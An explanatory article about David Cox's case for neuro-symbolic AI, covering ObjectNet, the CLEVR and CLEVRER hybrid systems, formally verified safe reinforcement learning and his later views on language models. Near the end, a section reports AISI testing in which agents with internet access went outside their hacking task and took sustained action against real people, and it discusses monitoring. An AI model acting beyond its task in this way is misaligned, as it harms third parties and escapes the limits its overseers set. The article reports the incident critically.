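# David Cox on neuro-symbolic AI as a path to trustworthy reasoning

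## Cox's case against relying on deep learning alone, 2017–2020

David Cox is an American neuroscientist who directs IBM's side of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which IBM runs with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). From 2017 to 2020 he argued in talks and interviews for neuro-symbolic AI, in which neural networks turn raw input, such as a photograph, into symbols, and explicit programs or logic then reason over them. He thought deep learning, the technique behind most of that decade's progress in AI, would not be enough by itself because it failed on unusual cases, needed too many examples, and worked in ways that even its builders did not fully understand.

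Cox earned his first degree, in biology and psychology, at Harvard and his doctorate, in neuroscience, at MIT. His IBM Research biography, *David D. Cox*, lists Harvard appointments in computer science, molecular and cellular biology, and brain science. His research there ranged from recordings in living brains to computer vision. He also co-founded several start-ups, including Perceptive Automata, which wrote software for self-driving cars.

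IBM announced the lab in September 2017, committed $240 million to it over ten years, and within months put Cox in charge of its side. In an e-mail interview at the time, Xconomy's *Chasing A.I. Breakthroughs*, he wrote that incremental progress would not be enough and that "we need to invent new paradigms for artificial intelligence". He already named merging classical AI with deep learning as one of the two directions that interested him most, and added that classical AI was an area "where IBM has great strength". His employer therefore had a stake in whether deep learning alone was enough, but that doesn't settle whether he was right.

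### Networks, symbols and three grades of AI

A neural network is a system of many simple connected units that learns its behaviour from examples, and deep learning stacks such units in many layers. On the podcast Voices in AI, recorded with host Byron Reese a little over a year after the lab's announcement, Cox emphasized that the networks' successes had come mostly from supervised learning. In this method, people label a great many images, and the network builds a statistical model that connects image to label. The network learns only from those images and that task. Cox also called deep learning a rebrand of the neural networks of the 1980s, which had become powerful once there was enough data and computing power.

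Unlike deep learning, symbolic AI represents facts as explicit symbols and reasons over them with stated rules or programs. Luke Dormehl, who interviewed Cox for Digital Trends' *Neuro-symbolic A.I. is the future of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of SIR, a program that computer scientist Bertram Raphael developed in 1964. If a user told SIR that John is a boy, that a boy is a person, that a person has two hands and that a hand has five fingers, it would work out that John has ten fingers.

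In *Neurosymbolic AI*, a lecture he gave at MIT in 2020, Cox used an apple to contrast neural networks with symbolic AI. The neural network produces only the label "Apple". For the symbolic side, he showed a diagram from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that connects the apple to the tree it came from, its kind (fruit), its parts, and its shape, size, colour and taste. A program can use the diagram, but not the label alone, to work out whether an apple would fit in a hand. However, the diagram doesn't help a program that has only a photograph.

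Cox fitted both approaches into a three-part scale from the Global Technology Outlook, IBM's annual technology forecast. Narrow AI does a single task in a single domain, sometimes faster and more accurately than any person. Broad AI, the lab's focus, works across tasks, domains and kinds of data, and can explain itself. General AI learns and reasons across domains with wide autonomy, and his slides dated it to "2050 and beyond". He told Reese that deep learning as it stood was narrow, however powerful. The scale let him criticise current systems without debating whether machines would ever match people, though he guessed that they would, possibly within a lifetime.

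### The three charges

Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy when inputs differ from the training data in ways that hardly trouble a person. Cox told Dormehl that many deep learning systems were "kind of 80-20 solutions" that got the common 80% of cases right and tended to fail on the rest. He used the 80% figure loosely. His example was a picture of a traffic light on fire, one of the odd pictures from data collection that staff shared at Perceptive Automata. A self-driving car company may have few or no such pictures in its training data. A human driver who has never seen a burning traffic light can still reason that it won't show whether to stop or go, that nearby drivers will be confused, and that drivers on the other road may have a working signal and behave as usual.

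On the podcast, Cox described captioning systems, which write a sentence about an image. They did well on pictures like those they had learned from. But they would describe an aeroplane about to crash as an aeroplane on the tarmac, and a family fleeing a flood as a family standing on a beach. "It's like they kind of missed the point," Cox said. In his view, the systems had learned correlations between inputs and outputs without any deeper understanding of the scene. In vision, the correlation was often with texture. He told Xconomy that many systems seemed to detect dogs by detecting dog fur. He liked to show audiences Meret Oppenheim's sculpture of a teacup, saucer and spoon covered in fur, which people recognise by its shape as a strange cup but leading image recognisers labelled a teddy bear.

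Reese asked whether narrow AI might improve step by step until it became general. Cox replied that climbing a mountain is one way to get closer to the moon, but it is still the wrong path. This is a much bigger claim than the one about captions, because Cox was forecasting that more of the same would not fix the bad captions that particular systems produced in about 2018. He hedged the claim, telling Reese that he agreed "at least in part".

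The second charge is that deep learning needs too much data. The usual wording, which is Dormehl's rather than Cox's, contrasts a person, who needs one or two examples of an object, with a network, which needs a great many labelled ones. In Voices in AI, Cox used the desk in front of him as an example. He knew that it was probably wood, that wood is solid and that solids don't pass through one another, and he had not learned how to deal with it from "lots and lots of labeled examples" or from many rounds of trial and error. In *David Cox* (2019), an interview in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, he said that companies talk about big data, but that the data they hold is often not the best or not in the right form. He expected breakthroughs within five years in doing more with less data.

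Cox's version of the criticism is better because it focuses on the background knowledge that lets a person learn from one example. Counting examples alone makes people look like more efficient learners than they are, since an adult who recognises a new gadget after one look has spent decades looking at other things. Cox's version leaves open how a machine should acquire such knowledge, and hand-written symbols are only one possibility.

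Cox said less about opacity than the articles around him suggest. The best-known argument is again Dormehl's, that nobody minds much if a music service can't explain a bad recommendation, but if a bank refuses someone a loan, or a self-driving car injures someone, "you'd better be able to explain why certain recommendations have been made". An applicant who doesn't know why a loan was refused can't contest the reasons, and investigators who can't trace a crash to its cause can't say whether it will happen again. Cox presumably agreed, since he put interpretable systems first when he listed for Reese what broad AI should offer. But his own complaint was more technical. "We don't really fully understand how the things we built work," he said of neural networks, and he blamed that for adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to fool a network.

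TechTarget's *Neuro-symbolic AI emerges as powerful new approach* quotes Cox at length, but its remarks about networks being opaque to human analysis come from Debu Chatterjee of the software company ServiceNow. The article's writer, rather than Cox, praised the formal guarantees of symbolic processing. Cox also opened a workshop on neuro-symbolic AI at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2020, but the organisers' abstract was the source that recommended the approach for problems with scarce data, higher stakes and a need for scrutiny.

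### ObjectNet

In his 2020 lecture, Cox supported his claim that deep learning is brittle with ObjectNet, a set of about 50,000 photographs for testing object recognition, as well as with anecdotes. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (*ObjectNet*, 2019) designed it to avoid the accidental regularities in ordinary image collections, where chairs mostly stand upright in rooms that suit them. Cox was not an author, but one of the eight authors worked at his lab, and an MIT-IBM project was among several funders.

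The team paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects at home. A phone app named an object without showing a picture of it, then randomly assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations, so a hammer was as likely to be on a bed as anywhere else. An animated box on the screen showed the pose. The team discarded nearly half of the 95,824 images submitted, many because workers who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen.

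ObjectNet has 313 object classes, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet, the standard image collection used to train most recognition models. The team tested six leading models from 2012 to 2018 on these shared classes, and their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The newer models scored higher on both sets, but the gap remained. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95%. The three controls seem to explain most of the models' loss in accuracy. Accuracy varied by 15 to 20 points between the best and worst settings of each control, and most of the loss disappeared when the team kept only the easier settings.

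Another of Barbu and colleagues' results concerns how much data deep learning needs. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, a widely used network that had scored 29% on the shared classes, using some of the new photographs. Its score rose to 39% with eight images per class and to only 50% with 64. On eleven other datasets, eight images per class had typically added about 37 percentage points.

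Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, soon questioned the size of the drop. He objected that the team had tested recognition models meant for images with one main object on whole scenes that often held several. He drew a box around the target in each of the 18,574 images of the shared classes and gave the models only what was inside. In his own runs this raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%. His whole-scene scores were lower than the original team's, however, so measured against their published figures the gain was only about 10 to 15 points. Even on the most generous assumption he put the remaining gap at 15 points or more, and he agreed with the original conclusion that deep models do badly on this test. The correction seems fair, except that the boxes spared the models from having to locate the target, and a self-driving car in traffic would not have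 a person drawing boxes for it.

Scores on ObjectNet have since risen sharply. *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, describes a network that reached 88.2% on the 113 shared classes and 79.0% on all 313, without any training on ObjectNet. It scored 85.4% on ImageNet. The two tests aren't quite comparable, since ImageNet has a thousand classes to choose from and the shared set has far fewer. *DINOv3* (2025) includes a stricter comparison, in which researchers train only a simple classifier on each network's output. In that comparison, the same network scored 80.2% on ObjectNet and roughly 89% on ImageNet, a gap of about nine points, down from more than forty.

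Barbu and colleagues had suspected that the benefits of more data would run out and that the next big improvement might need a different architecture. The Meta network has no symbolic reasoner and learned from 5.4 billion image-caption pairs and 22 million videos. On this test, at least, scaling up deep learning was mostly enough, though the amount of data required makes Cox's second criticism look stronger.

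AI models still do worse than people on unusual pictures. In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a test with visual illusions and anomalies, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69% and people scored 93%. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for some stronger models released since then on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws and paper folding. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard versions and 80.6% on altered ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 71.3% to 48.7%. None of these models had been trained on the standard puzzles, so some of the drop may only mean that the altered ones are harder. The drop is still much smaller than the one in 2019, at least for the best model.

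### What symbolic AI had been waiting for

Cox did not want to abandon neural networks. He told Reese that broad AI meant pressing the reset button while keeping what works. Neural networks had needed data and computing power that took decades to arrive, and he thought symbolic methods had also been held back by a missing ingredient. He told TechTarget that this ingredient was deep learning, rather than data or computing power.

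Symbolic AI programs cannot use images, video or speech until these are converted into symbols, such as statements about the objects in a photograph. People used to do much of this by hand. Neural networks are good at this conversion, and once they have produced the symbols, decades of work on logic and planning become usable. In Cox's terms, the network does the learning, which means extracting statistical structure from messy data, and the symbolic part does the reasoning, which means drawing connections in situations the data never covered. The first examples he pointed to were small systems that answer questions about pictures.

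He applied the same division to language. He told TechTarget that BERT and GPT, early language models from Google and OpenAI, found statistical regularities, which was not the same as understanding. Such models were impressive, he said, but "they are not sufficient".

This design offers a possible answer to all three charges. Rules can cover a case that the data did not, stated knowledge can take the place of some examples, and a program leaves a list of steps that a person can read. The design is weakest where the logic relies on the network's output. If the network mistakes a teacup for a teddy bear, the logic will reason correctly about the wrong object. Chatterjee made a related point in the TechTarget article, saying that symbolic reasoning does not tolerate ambiguity and that one false assumption can render a whole system meaningless. The burning traffic light presents the same problem,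 since a car can reason about the fire only if its network first detects it.

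## The hybrid systems he offered as evidence, 2018–2020

The question-answering systems in Cox's 2020 MIT lecture came from a group around Josh Tenenbaum, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. Cox presented the results as evidence for his case, but he did not co-write any of the three papers he relied on most. Tenenbaum, Jiajun Wu (then a doctoral student at MIT), Chuang Gan of the MIT-IBM lab and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind co-wrote all three, and Kexin Yi of Harvard is joint first author of two. IBM or the joint lab helped fund each paper.

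### How NS-VQA answers a question

The simplest of the systems is NS-VQA (neural-symbolic visual question answering). Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested it on CLEVR in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*. CLEVR is a set of 100,000 computer-drawn images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in different sizes, colours and materials, with questions that a program generated from 90 templates. Cox's example question was "Are there an equal number of large things and metal spheres?"

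A vision network outlines each object in the image and writes a row for it in a table. A language network translates the question into a short program. An executor, which is ordinary Python code that the researchers wrote and which learns nothing, then runs the program on the table. Suppose the vision network has produced this invented table:

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
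| 1 | large | red | metal | sphere |
| 2 | large | green | metal | cube |
| 3 | large | blue | rubber | cylinder |
| 4 | small | yellow | metal | sphere |
| 5 | small | grey | metal | sphere |
| 6 | small | cyan | rubber | sphere |

In the notation of Cox's slide, the program for his question is:

`equal_number(count(filter_size(Scene, Large)), count(filter_material(filter_shape(Scene, Sphere), Metal)))`

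The executor reads only the table, not the picture, and runs the program from the inside out. It keeps the large objects (1, 2 and 3) and counts three. It then keeps the spheres (1, 4, 5 and 6), drops object 6 because it is rubber, and again counts three. The two counts match, so the answer is yes. This list of steps is the program trace, which anyone can read.

Only the networks need training. The team trained the vision networks on 4,000 images with every object outlined and described. The language network trained first on a small set of questions paired with correct programs, then on questions paired only with answers. For the latter, the network generated a program, the executor ran it, and a correct answer reinforced the choices the network had made.

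### Learning what "red" means

NS-VQA works from a fixed list of colours and needs scenes with descriptions to learn them. *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for those descriptions. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Wu and Tenenbaum led the project, and the lead author, Jiayuan Mao, was a Tsinghua University undergraduate visiting MIT.

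In the Concept Learner, a network turns each object into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. A further network, the colour operator, maps that vector into a "colour space" meant to hold only what matters for colour. The word "red" has a vector in the same space, and the system calculates the probability that an object o is red from how close the two are:

P(o is red) = σ((cos(Colour(o), v_red) − γ) / τ)

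Here v_red is the vector for the word, cos measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, γ and τ are constants, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

Before training, v_red has no connection to redness. Suppose an image shows a red cube and a green sphere, and the question is "What is the shape of the red object?" If v_red lies nearer the green object, the program selects the sphere and fails to give the correct answer, "Cube". Because each step of this executor passes on probabilities rather than a firm yes or no, the training procedure can calculate which small changes to v_red and the colour operator would have made "cube" more likely, and then apply them. Over many questions, the representations of the word "red" and of red objects move closer together in the space, although nobody has labelled any object as red.

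Mao and colleagues found their curriculum essential. It began with questions about single objects in scenes of no more than three, went on to relations such as "left of", and ended with long questions.

The researchers still wrote the operations, decided in advance that objects have a colour, shape, size and material, and used an object detector trained on 4,000 images with boxes around the objects. Cox acknowledged this and arranged the systems by how much people had to define beforehand, from NS-VQA to the Concept Learner to a later Metaconcept Learner, which also learned from questions about concepts, such as whether red is the same kind of concept as green. His next goal was real-world images. Mao and colleagues had already tried their system on photographs, where it did about as well as competing neural systems.

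### Accuracy

Cox claimed three advantages for NS-VQA, beginning with its 99.8% accuracy on CLEVR, which he called "effectively perfect". The same slide listed accuracies of 92.6% for people and between 95.5% and 99.1% for five rivals. These figures contradict an opinion that Digital Trends attributed to Cox in January 2020, that the question about large things and metal spheres was "next to impossible for today's state-of-the-art neural networks".

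Two of the five rivals, IEP and TbD, are less purely neural than the others. They learned from 700,000 annotated examples to translate questions into programs, but they use neural networks to carry out the steps. The other three used no programs and still scored 95.5% to 98.9%. The best of them, MAC, scored 99.4% on questions that compare two counts, as Cox's example does, while people scored 86.4%. NS-VQA was a real improvement, with about two mistakes per thousand questions compared with nine for TbD, but neural networks could already do well on the test.

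The hybrid did much worse on a variant of CLEVR. In the training images, cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. The test images swapped the two sets of colours. NS-VQA's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, lower than all four neural models in the comparison, which scored between 68.7% and 78.8%. Its vision network had learned to identify shapes by colour. Cox criticised deep learning for this kind of brittleness, and the symbolic executor did not prevent it.

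Yi and colleagues raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4% by training a separate shape network on grey versions of the images, without changing the language network or the executor. The Concept Learner scored 98.9% on the swapped colours, using separate operators for colour and shape that the team had trained beforehand and held fixed.

### What the "1% of the data" counts

The second advantage Cox cited was that NS-VQA reached high accuracy with "just 1%" of the data that other methods require. The figure probably comes from a run in which Yi and colleagues used 9,000 training questions, each with its answer and correct program, and still reached 99.8% accuracy. CLEVR has about 700,000 training questions, so 9,000 is about 1.3% of them.

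Yi and colleagues also reached 99.8% with only 270 annotated programs, three for each template, but in that run they then trained the language network on all the question-answer pairs. The score fell to 89.5% with 180 programs and 74.4% with 90.

Neither count includes the 4,000 images used to train the vision networks. Each image was labelled with the outline, shape, size, colour, material and three-dimensional position of every object. The software that drew the images could supply these labels automatically, but people would have to label photographs by hand. MAC needed neither these labels nor any programs. The 1% is therefore misleading as a measure of everything people had to provide, though it is a fair count of questions.

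The Concept Learner is better evidence for Cox's claim. It scored 98.9% after training on 5,000 images and 100,000 questions, about 7% and 14% of the full training set. MAC and TbD scored 67.3% and 54.2% when trained on a tenth of the images. Mao and colleagues credit the separation of concepts from reasoning. Their system had to learn what "red" looks like, but its executor already contained the rules for filtering and counting. MAC and TbD, which are neural models, had to learn both.

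That fits Cox's argument that people can learn from few examples because they have background knowledge. It also depends on the researchers knowing beforehand which operations the questions would require.

After training on scenes with fewer than six objects and on simpler questions, the Concept Learner also lost almost no accuracy on larger scenes and longer questions, scoring 98.8%. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025), a paper on the same line of work, cites this result and reports "a significant performance drop" for all the rivals. The drop was about five points for IEP and seven for TbD, which left both above 90%. The systems that write explicit programs, including the Concept Learner, also had language networks already trained on the full range of questions, so this was mainly a test of vision and execution.

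### What a program trace explains

As evidence of transparency, Cox compared NS-VQA's traces with IEP's. One question asked for the number of cylinders that are either small, brown and matte or grey. NS-VQA's program selected the small brown rubber objects, selected the grey ones, merged the two groups, kept the cylinders and counted one. IEP's program also filtered for large and cyan objects, which were irrelevant to the question, and after many more steps answered two.

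In Cox's other example, both systems answered "no", but IEP again used dozens of irrelevant steps. This case is more worrying because checking the answer would not have exposed the bad program. According to Yi and colleagues, IEP often reached correct answers this way. After training on 9,000 annotated programs, it recovered the right program only about half the time, while NS-VQA did so 88% of the time after training on 500.

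NS-VQA's trace is also a more faithful record than IEP's. In NS-VQA, a step named "filter_brown" is a few lines of code that select the brown objects, whereas in IEP it is a neural network that may or may not do so. The exception is that if two neighbouring steps in NS-VQA's program don't fit together, the executor picks an answer at random.

The trace is less useful when the vision network makes the mistake. Suppose the network had listed object 6 in the invented table above as metal. The executor would count four metal spheres and answer "no", and every step would be valid. A person could find the bad row by comparing the table with the picture, and Kohli made the same point in Knowable Magazine, saying that one can check which module failed. But the trace doesn't show why the network mistook rubber for metal, because that happened before the trace's first step. In the test with swapped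 colours, confirming the cause took an extra experiment with grey images.

Cox told the magazine that hybrids have "symbolic choke points", where information has to pass through symbols that people can read. This seems to describe both the benefit and its limit fairly, since everything before the choke point is as opaque as in any other network. The Concept Learner's choke point is also less clear-cut than NS-VQA's. Its trace can show that an object is probably red, but that probability comes from how close two vectors are.

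### Questions about collisions

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) moved from CLEVR's still images to video, with 20,000 simulated five-second clips of objects colliding on a tabletop and more than 300,000 questions. The questions are descriptive (what happened), explanatory (what was responsible for an event), predictive (what will happen next) and counterfactual (what would have happened if, say, the cyan cylinder had not been there).

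Their hybrid, NS-DR, adds a network that learns how objects move and collide. For a counterfactual question, this network predicts how the other objects would move if one were removed, and the executor then runs the question's program on the predicted events. The best rival overall was a version of MAC that also received object outlines and labels. NS-DR scored only slightly higher than this version on descriptive questions but much higher on the rest.

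A year later, *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) introduced Aloe, a neural network that beat NS-DR on all four kinds of question. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. For the last three kinds, an answer counts as correct only if the system judges every option correctly.

| System | Type | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
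|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (V+) | neural | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | hybrid | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
| Aloe | neural | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |

Knowable Magazine reported that NS-DR scored about 74% on counterfactual questions. That is its accuracy on individual answer options, where guessing gets 50%. It got every option right on fewer than half of the questions. Yi and colleagues attributed the weakness to long-range motion prediction, which a neural network handled, and acknowledged that the labels their system needed would be hard to get outside a simulation.

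Aloe uses neural networks in place of a program and executor. One network splits each frame into objects without labels. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then relates every object in every frame to every other and to the words of the question. The team also hid some objects during training and trained the transformer to fill them in. Aloe's only labels were the correct answers, whereas NS-DR had needed annotated frames and 1,000 programs.

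This result weakens Cox's case more than the CLEVR scores do, because the hybrids had their clearest lead on causal questions. As late as October 2020, Kohli was still calling such reasoning extremely difficult for deep networks. Ding and colleagues' model worked without hand-written rules, but it still depended on dividing the scene into objects, as the hybrids did. When they replaced the objects with ordinary image features, its counterfactual score fell to 32.4%.

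The hybrid did not always need less data either. Aloe matched the previous best systems overall with 50% to 60% of the labelled data, but on counterfactual questions it scored only 37% with half the labels, lower than NS-DR scored with all of them.

The hybrid was also harder to reuse. Ding and colleagues applied Aloe to two other tests, one on tracking hidden objects and one on working out which objects set off a machine. On the second, Aloe scored 94% and the best hybrid scored 67%. They point out that moving NS-DR to the tracking test would require rewriting its whole symbolic module. Cox wanted to extend the approach much further, to business questions such as "Why is our database down?" Kohli himself worried that it might not scale, since "the symbolic part is still minimal". Ding and colleagues concede, however, that hybrids are easier to interpret, and they tested Aloe only on artificial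 scenes.

### Proofs that limit a learner's actions

Cox's lecture also briefly covered a different use of symbols, to limit what a network may do. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so a simulated car normally learns not to crash by crashing. Cox credited the work on this problem to Nathan Fulton, by then at IBM, but Fulton and Platzer had developed the original method at Carnegie Mellon University. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* combined learning with formal verification, which uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property.

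They start with a statement of this form:

init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe

It means that if the system starts in a state that meets the condition "init", then "safe" stays true however many times the controller acts ("ctrl") and the physical world responds ("plant"). For a car following another, "safe" means the gap never falls below zero. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof, and a companion algorithm derives two run-time checks from it, one for whether the proof covers an action and one for whether the world has just moved as the equations predict. While the world moves as predicted, the learner may choose only from the proven actions. Otherwise, the method lifts the restriction, because the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer those actions.

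Fulton and Platzer tried this on simulated cruise control. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned controllers from 12,848 starting states. The ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of them and the restricted learner from none. But the proof covers only crashes. The restricted learner held a steady distance from just 473 starting states, compared with 72 for the ordinary learner, and fell too far behind the car in front from the rest.

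The guarantee holds only if the equations describe the environment accurately and the learner can observe the environment's whole state directly. When Fulton and Platzer randomly shifted the cars' positions in 5% of cases, crashes recurred from three to seven starting states, depending on the length of training. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) loosened the first condition by starting with several candidate models. The learner drops a model once observations contradict it and takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model. At least one of the candidates must still be accurate.

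*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) deals with the second condition by letting the learner work from images. A neural network locates the objects that matter for safety, and the proof now assumes that it places each one within a known distance of its true position. If the network misses a pedestrian, that assumption fails and the guarantee no longer covers the pedestrian. In four simulated environments, the restricted learner took no unsafe actions during training, while an ordinary one took between 3,733 and 13,983.

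## From hybrid systems to language models, 2021–2025

By 2023 Cox had become IBM's vice president for AI models while still directing its side of the MIT-IBM lab. He was in charge of building Granite, IBM's family of large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A few years earlier he had described the first large language models as impressive but insufficient.

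### Foundation models and the price of labels

Smart Talks with IBM's *Transformations in AI* (2024) is a rebroadcast of an interview that Cox gave the journalist Jacob Goldstein in 2023, soon after IBM launched its watsonx AI products. The episode's description includes the line "This is a paid advertisement from IBM". The episode is therefore better evidence of what IBM wanted customers to hear than of any doubts Cox had.

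His main subject was the foundation model, which developers train once on broad, mostly unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks. Supervised learning can use only labelled data, and "there's only so many labels that exist in the world". Self-supervised learning removes that limit. A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next word of a text, so the right answer is already in the text. After this training, Cox said, a few examples of a task may be enough to adapt the model to it.

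Cox used to joke that the trouble with automation was that it was too labour-intensive. He estimated that 80% to 90% of the work of building an AI system went into data. He compared each system to a dam, which is worth building only on a big river, while most of a company's data sits in puddles and creeks. A foundation model makes the small jobs worth automating too.

This answers his old objection that deep learning needs too much data, but only for the models' users. A company that wants to sort customer complaints no longer has to label thousands of them. The company that trains the model needs far more data than before, and Cox presented this as the advantage of the method, since it "lets you use even more data". He had also left open how a machine should get the background knowledge that lets people learn from few examples. Training on a large part of the world's text turned out to be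 one way, without anyone having to write the knowledge down as symbols.

Neither man mentioned symbolic reasoning. Goldstein asked about the lab's most important outcomes, which gave Cox an obvious chance to bring up the systems that answer questions about pictures. Cox talked instead about how the lab could "jump on" a big change such as foundation models. His later examples included a generative system, built with an MIT engineering professor, that designs mechanical linkages with twenty bars. He said a person using an ordinary computer program can manage at most five or six. His silence about hybrids is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because the advertisement was for something else.

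Cox acknowledged language models' faults. When he asked ChatGPT for his biography, it began correctly but then wrongly described him as a British-born academic with British awards. The problem resembles the one he had seen in captioning systems. His remedy in 2020 would presumably have included an explicit reasoner, but in 2023 he said only that "we need to figure out how to close those gaps".

In the interview, Cox said he expected people to describe what they wanted in ordinary words and have AI write the code. This part of the interview resembles his earlier work, although he didn't make the connection. A neural network would translate a sentence into a program for a conventional computer to run, much as NS-VQA did with questions about cubes and spheres.

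Other IBM researchers continued the older programme. Alexander Gray, the company's vice president of AI foundations, opened a two-day neuro-symbolic workshop in January 2022, with Josh Tenenbaum and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among the invited speakers. In its summary of the event, IBM described logical neural networks, a design meant to be both neural and symbolic, as the core of its research in this area. A summer school followed that August. For a five-day workshop in January 2023, IBM listed three goals: learning with less data, generalising to unfamiliar data, and "explainability by construction". These goals closely correspond to Cox's three criticisms of deep learning. The organisers only hypothesised that symbolic knowledge and reasoning would help meet them.

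### Tools with a specification

Cox gave a fuller account of his views in March 2025, when Ian Krietzberg interviewed him at the HumanX conference in Las Vegas for the podcast The Deep View: Conversations. Symbolic AI doesn't come up there either. Much of the conversation is about how easily people misjudge a machine that writes well. "We tend to expect intelligence to come all in one package," Cox said, so people reading fluent text are slow to notice when the facts are wrong or the reasoning is "completely garbage".

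His example was ELIZA, an early chatbot that played a psychotherapist by turning statements into questions. If a user said their brother was angry, it would ask why he was angry. Cox said people at first thought its developers had solved intelligence, and later found the idea ridiculous. Nobody knows beforehand whether a new system is a real advance or another ELIZA. Cox thought this was a good reason to have neuroscientists on AI teams, because they are used to designing experiments that keep them from fooling themselves.

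Cox didn't object to a chatbot that uses the word "I", though he was uneasy about giving one a gender and wanted AI systems always labelled as such. He was more bothered by programmers who had started to treat models as characters. Some wrote a backstory for each agent, and one promised the model a million dollars for succeeding. Another found that an agent passed on its information better when its instructions included a dying android's speech from the film *Blade Runner*. Cox accepted that this might work, given all the human writing the models had been trained on, but as a former computer science professor, he said, "I don't love it."

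Cox thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, was ill-defined and distracting. He was not sure he wanted "an independent entity with its own goals"; he wanted tools. Someone building a tool for a task can specify how well it has to work and which errors are tolerable, and can then tell when it isn't ready. He asked of the "digital God" that some developers hoped to build, "What is the spec on that one?" He also thought that people who believe they are talking to a superintelligence let their guard down, when they should be adding checks for the model's frequent mistakes.

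In 2019 Cox had "no doubt" that human-level machines would come. He didn't withdraw that forecast in 2025, and expecting such machines is consistent with thinking them a poor goal, but his emphasis had changed a great deal. General AI had been the last step on the IBM scale he used in his lectures. Now he saw no direct line from useful tools to AGI, "whatever that is". IBM's position was less clear. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a Nature feature that Scientific American reprinted in November 2025, gives IBM as an example of a company backing neuro-symbolic techniques as a path to AGI.

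Cox's view also suited what IBM was selling. In Tech Brew's *Why IBM is focused on small language models*, from the same conference, he described a choice between pursuing one all-knowing model and building ordinary business software that can finally read a company's documents. Banks kept telling him about their piles of old scans. He said that a business doesn't need a human-resources chatbot that knows advanced physics, and that the unneeded knowledge costs it money.

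He took the same view of regulation. He thought rules restricting models above a certain size looked like regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. "We should regulate the use, not the technology intrinsically," he told Krietzberg. A system that helps to make healthcare decisions is high-risk because lives depend on it, and existing healthcare rules can be updated to cover it. It's hard to say how much IBM's interests influenced his position. Size limits would mostly spare a company that specialises in small models, so here Cox was arguing against a rule that would have hurt his rivals more. But rules about use tend to shift the burden from the firm that trained a model towards the customer who deploys it.

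### When a tool exceeds its task

Cox called some worries about AI safety "wild" and attributed them to the AGI narrative. But a system may be dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its makers were trying to build. Businesses want agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps. More capable agents can find more steps that nobody thought to forbid. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes fail to.

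One of those incidents happened in AISI's own testing. The institute had given agents internet access to test their hacking skills, and in a small number of runs they went outside the task and took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access, added monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designs them.

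The episode supports Cox's engineering advice, since these are the kinds of precaution he recommends. But it counts against his dismissal of the danger, because the agents had a defined task and no one had asked for a digital God. It also counts against regulating uses alone, because the harm didn't come from the intended use. To prevent it, a regulator would have had to consider what the model could do. Model size is a crude measure of capability, but Cox's objection to size doesn't apply to capability itself.

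### Brittleness in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One shows some coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

The team also wrote the questions in families of four close variants and asked them repeatedly. The same five models averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Random errors alone would cause part of this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore doesn't prove that the models are unusually sensitive to small changes, but it matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. The questions were also harder for machines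 than a random sample of easy ones would be, because the team built each family from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less there than it did on text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about pictures, also attributes most failures to perception. Of 8,573 failures by 24 models, 53% were errors of perception, such as missing the decisive clue or misidentifying a person. Only 5% were failures of abstract reasoning, and the remaining 41% or so were failures to infer something the picture implies but doesn't show.

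This weakens the case for the hybrid design as Cox presented it in 2020, because most of these errors happen before the symbolic part runs. The 41% is more favourable to Cox, since stored common sense might help there, as it helps a driver who sees a burning traffic light.

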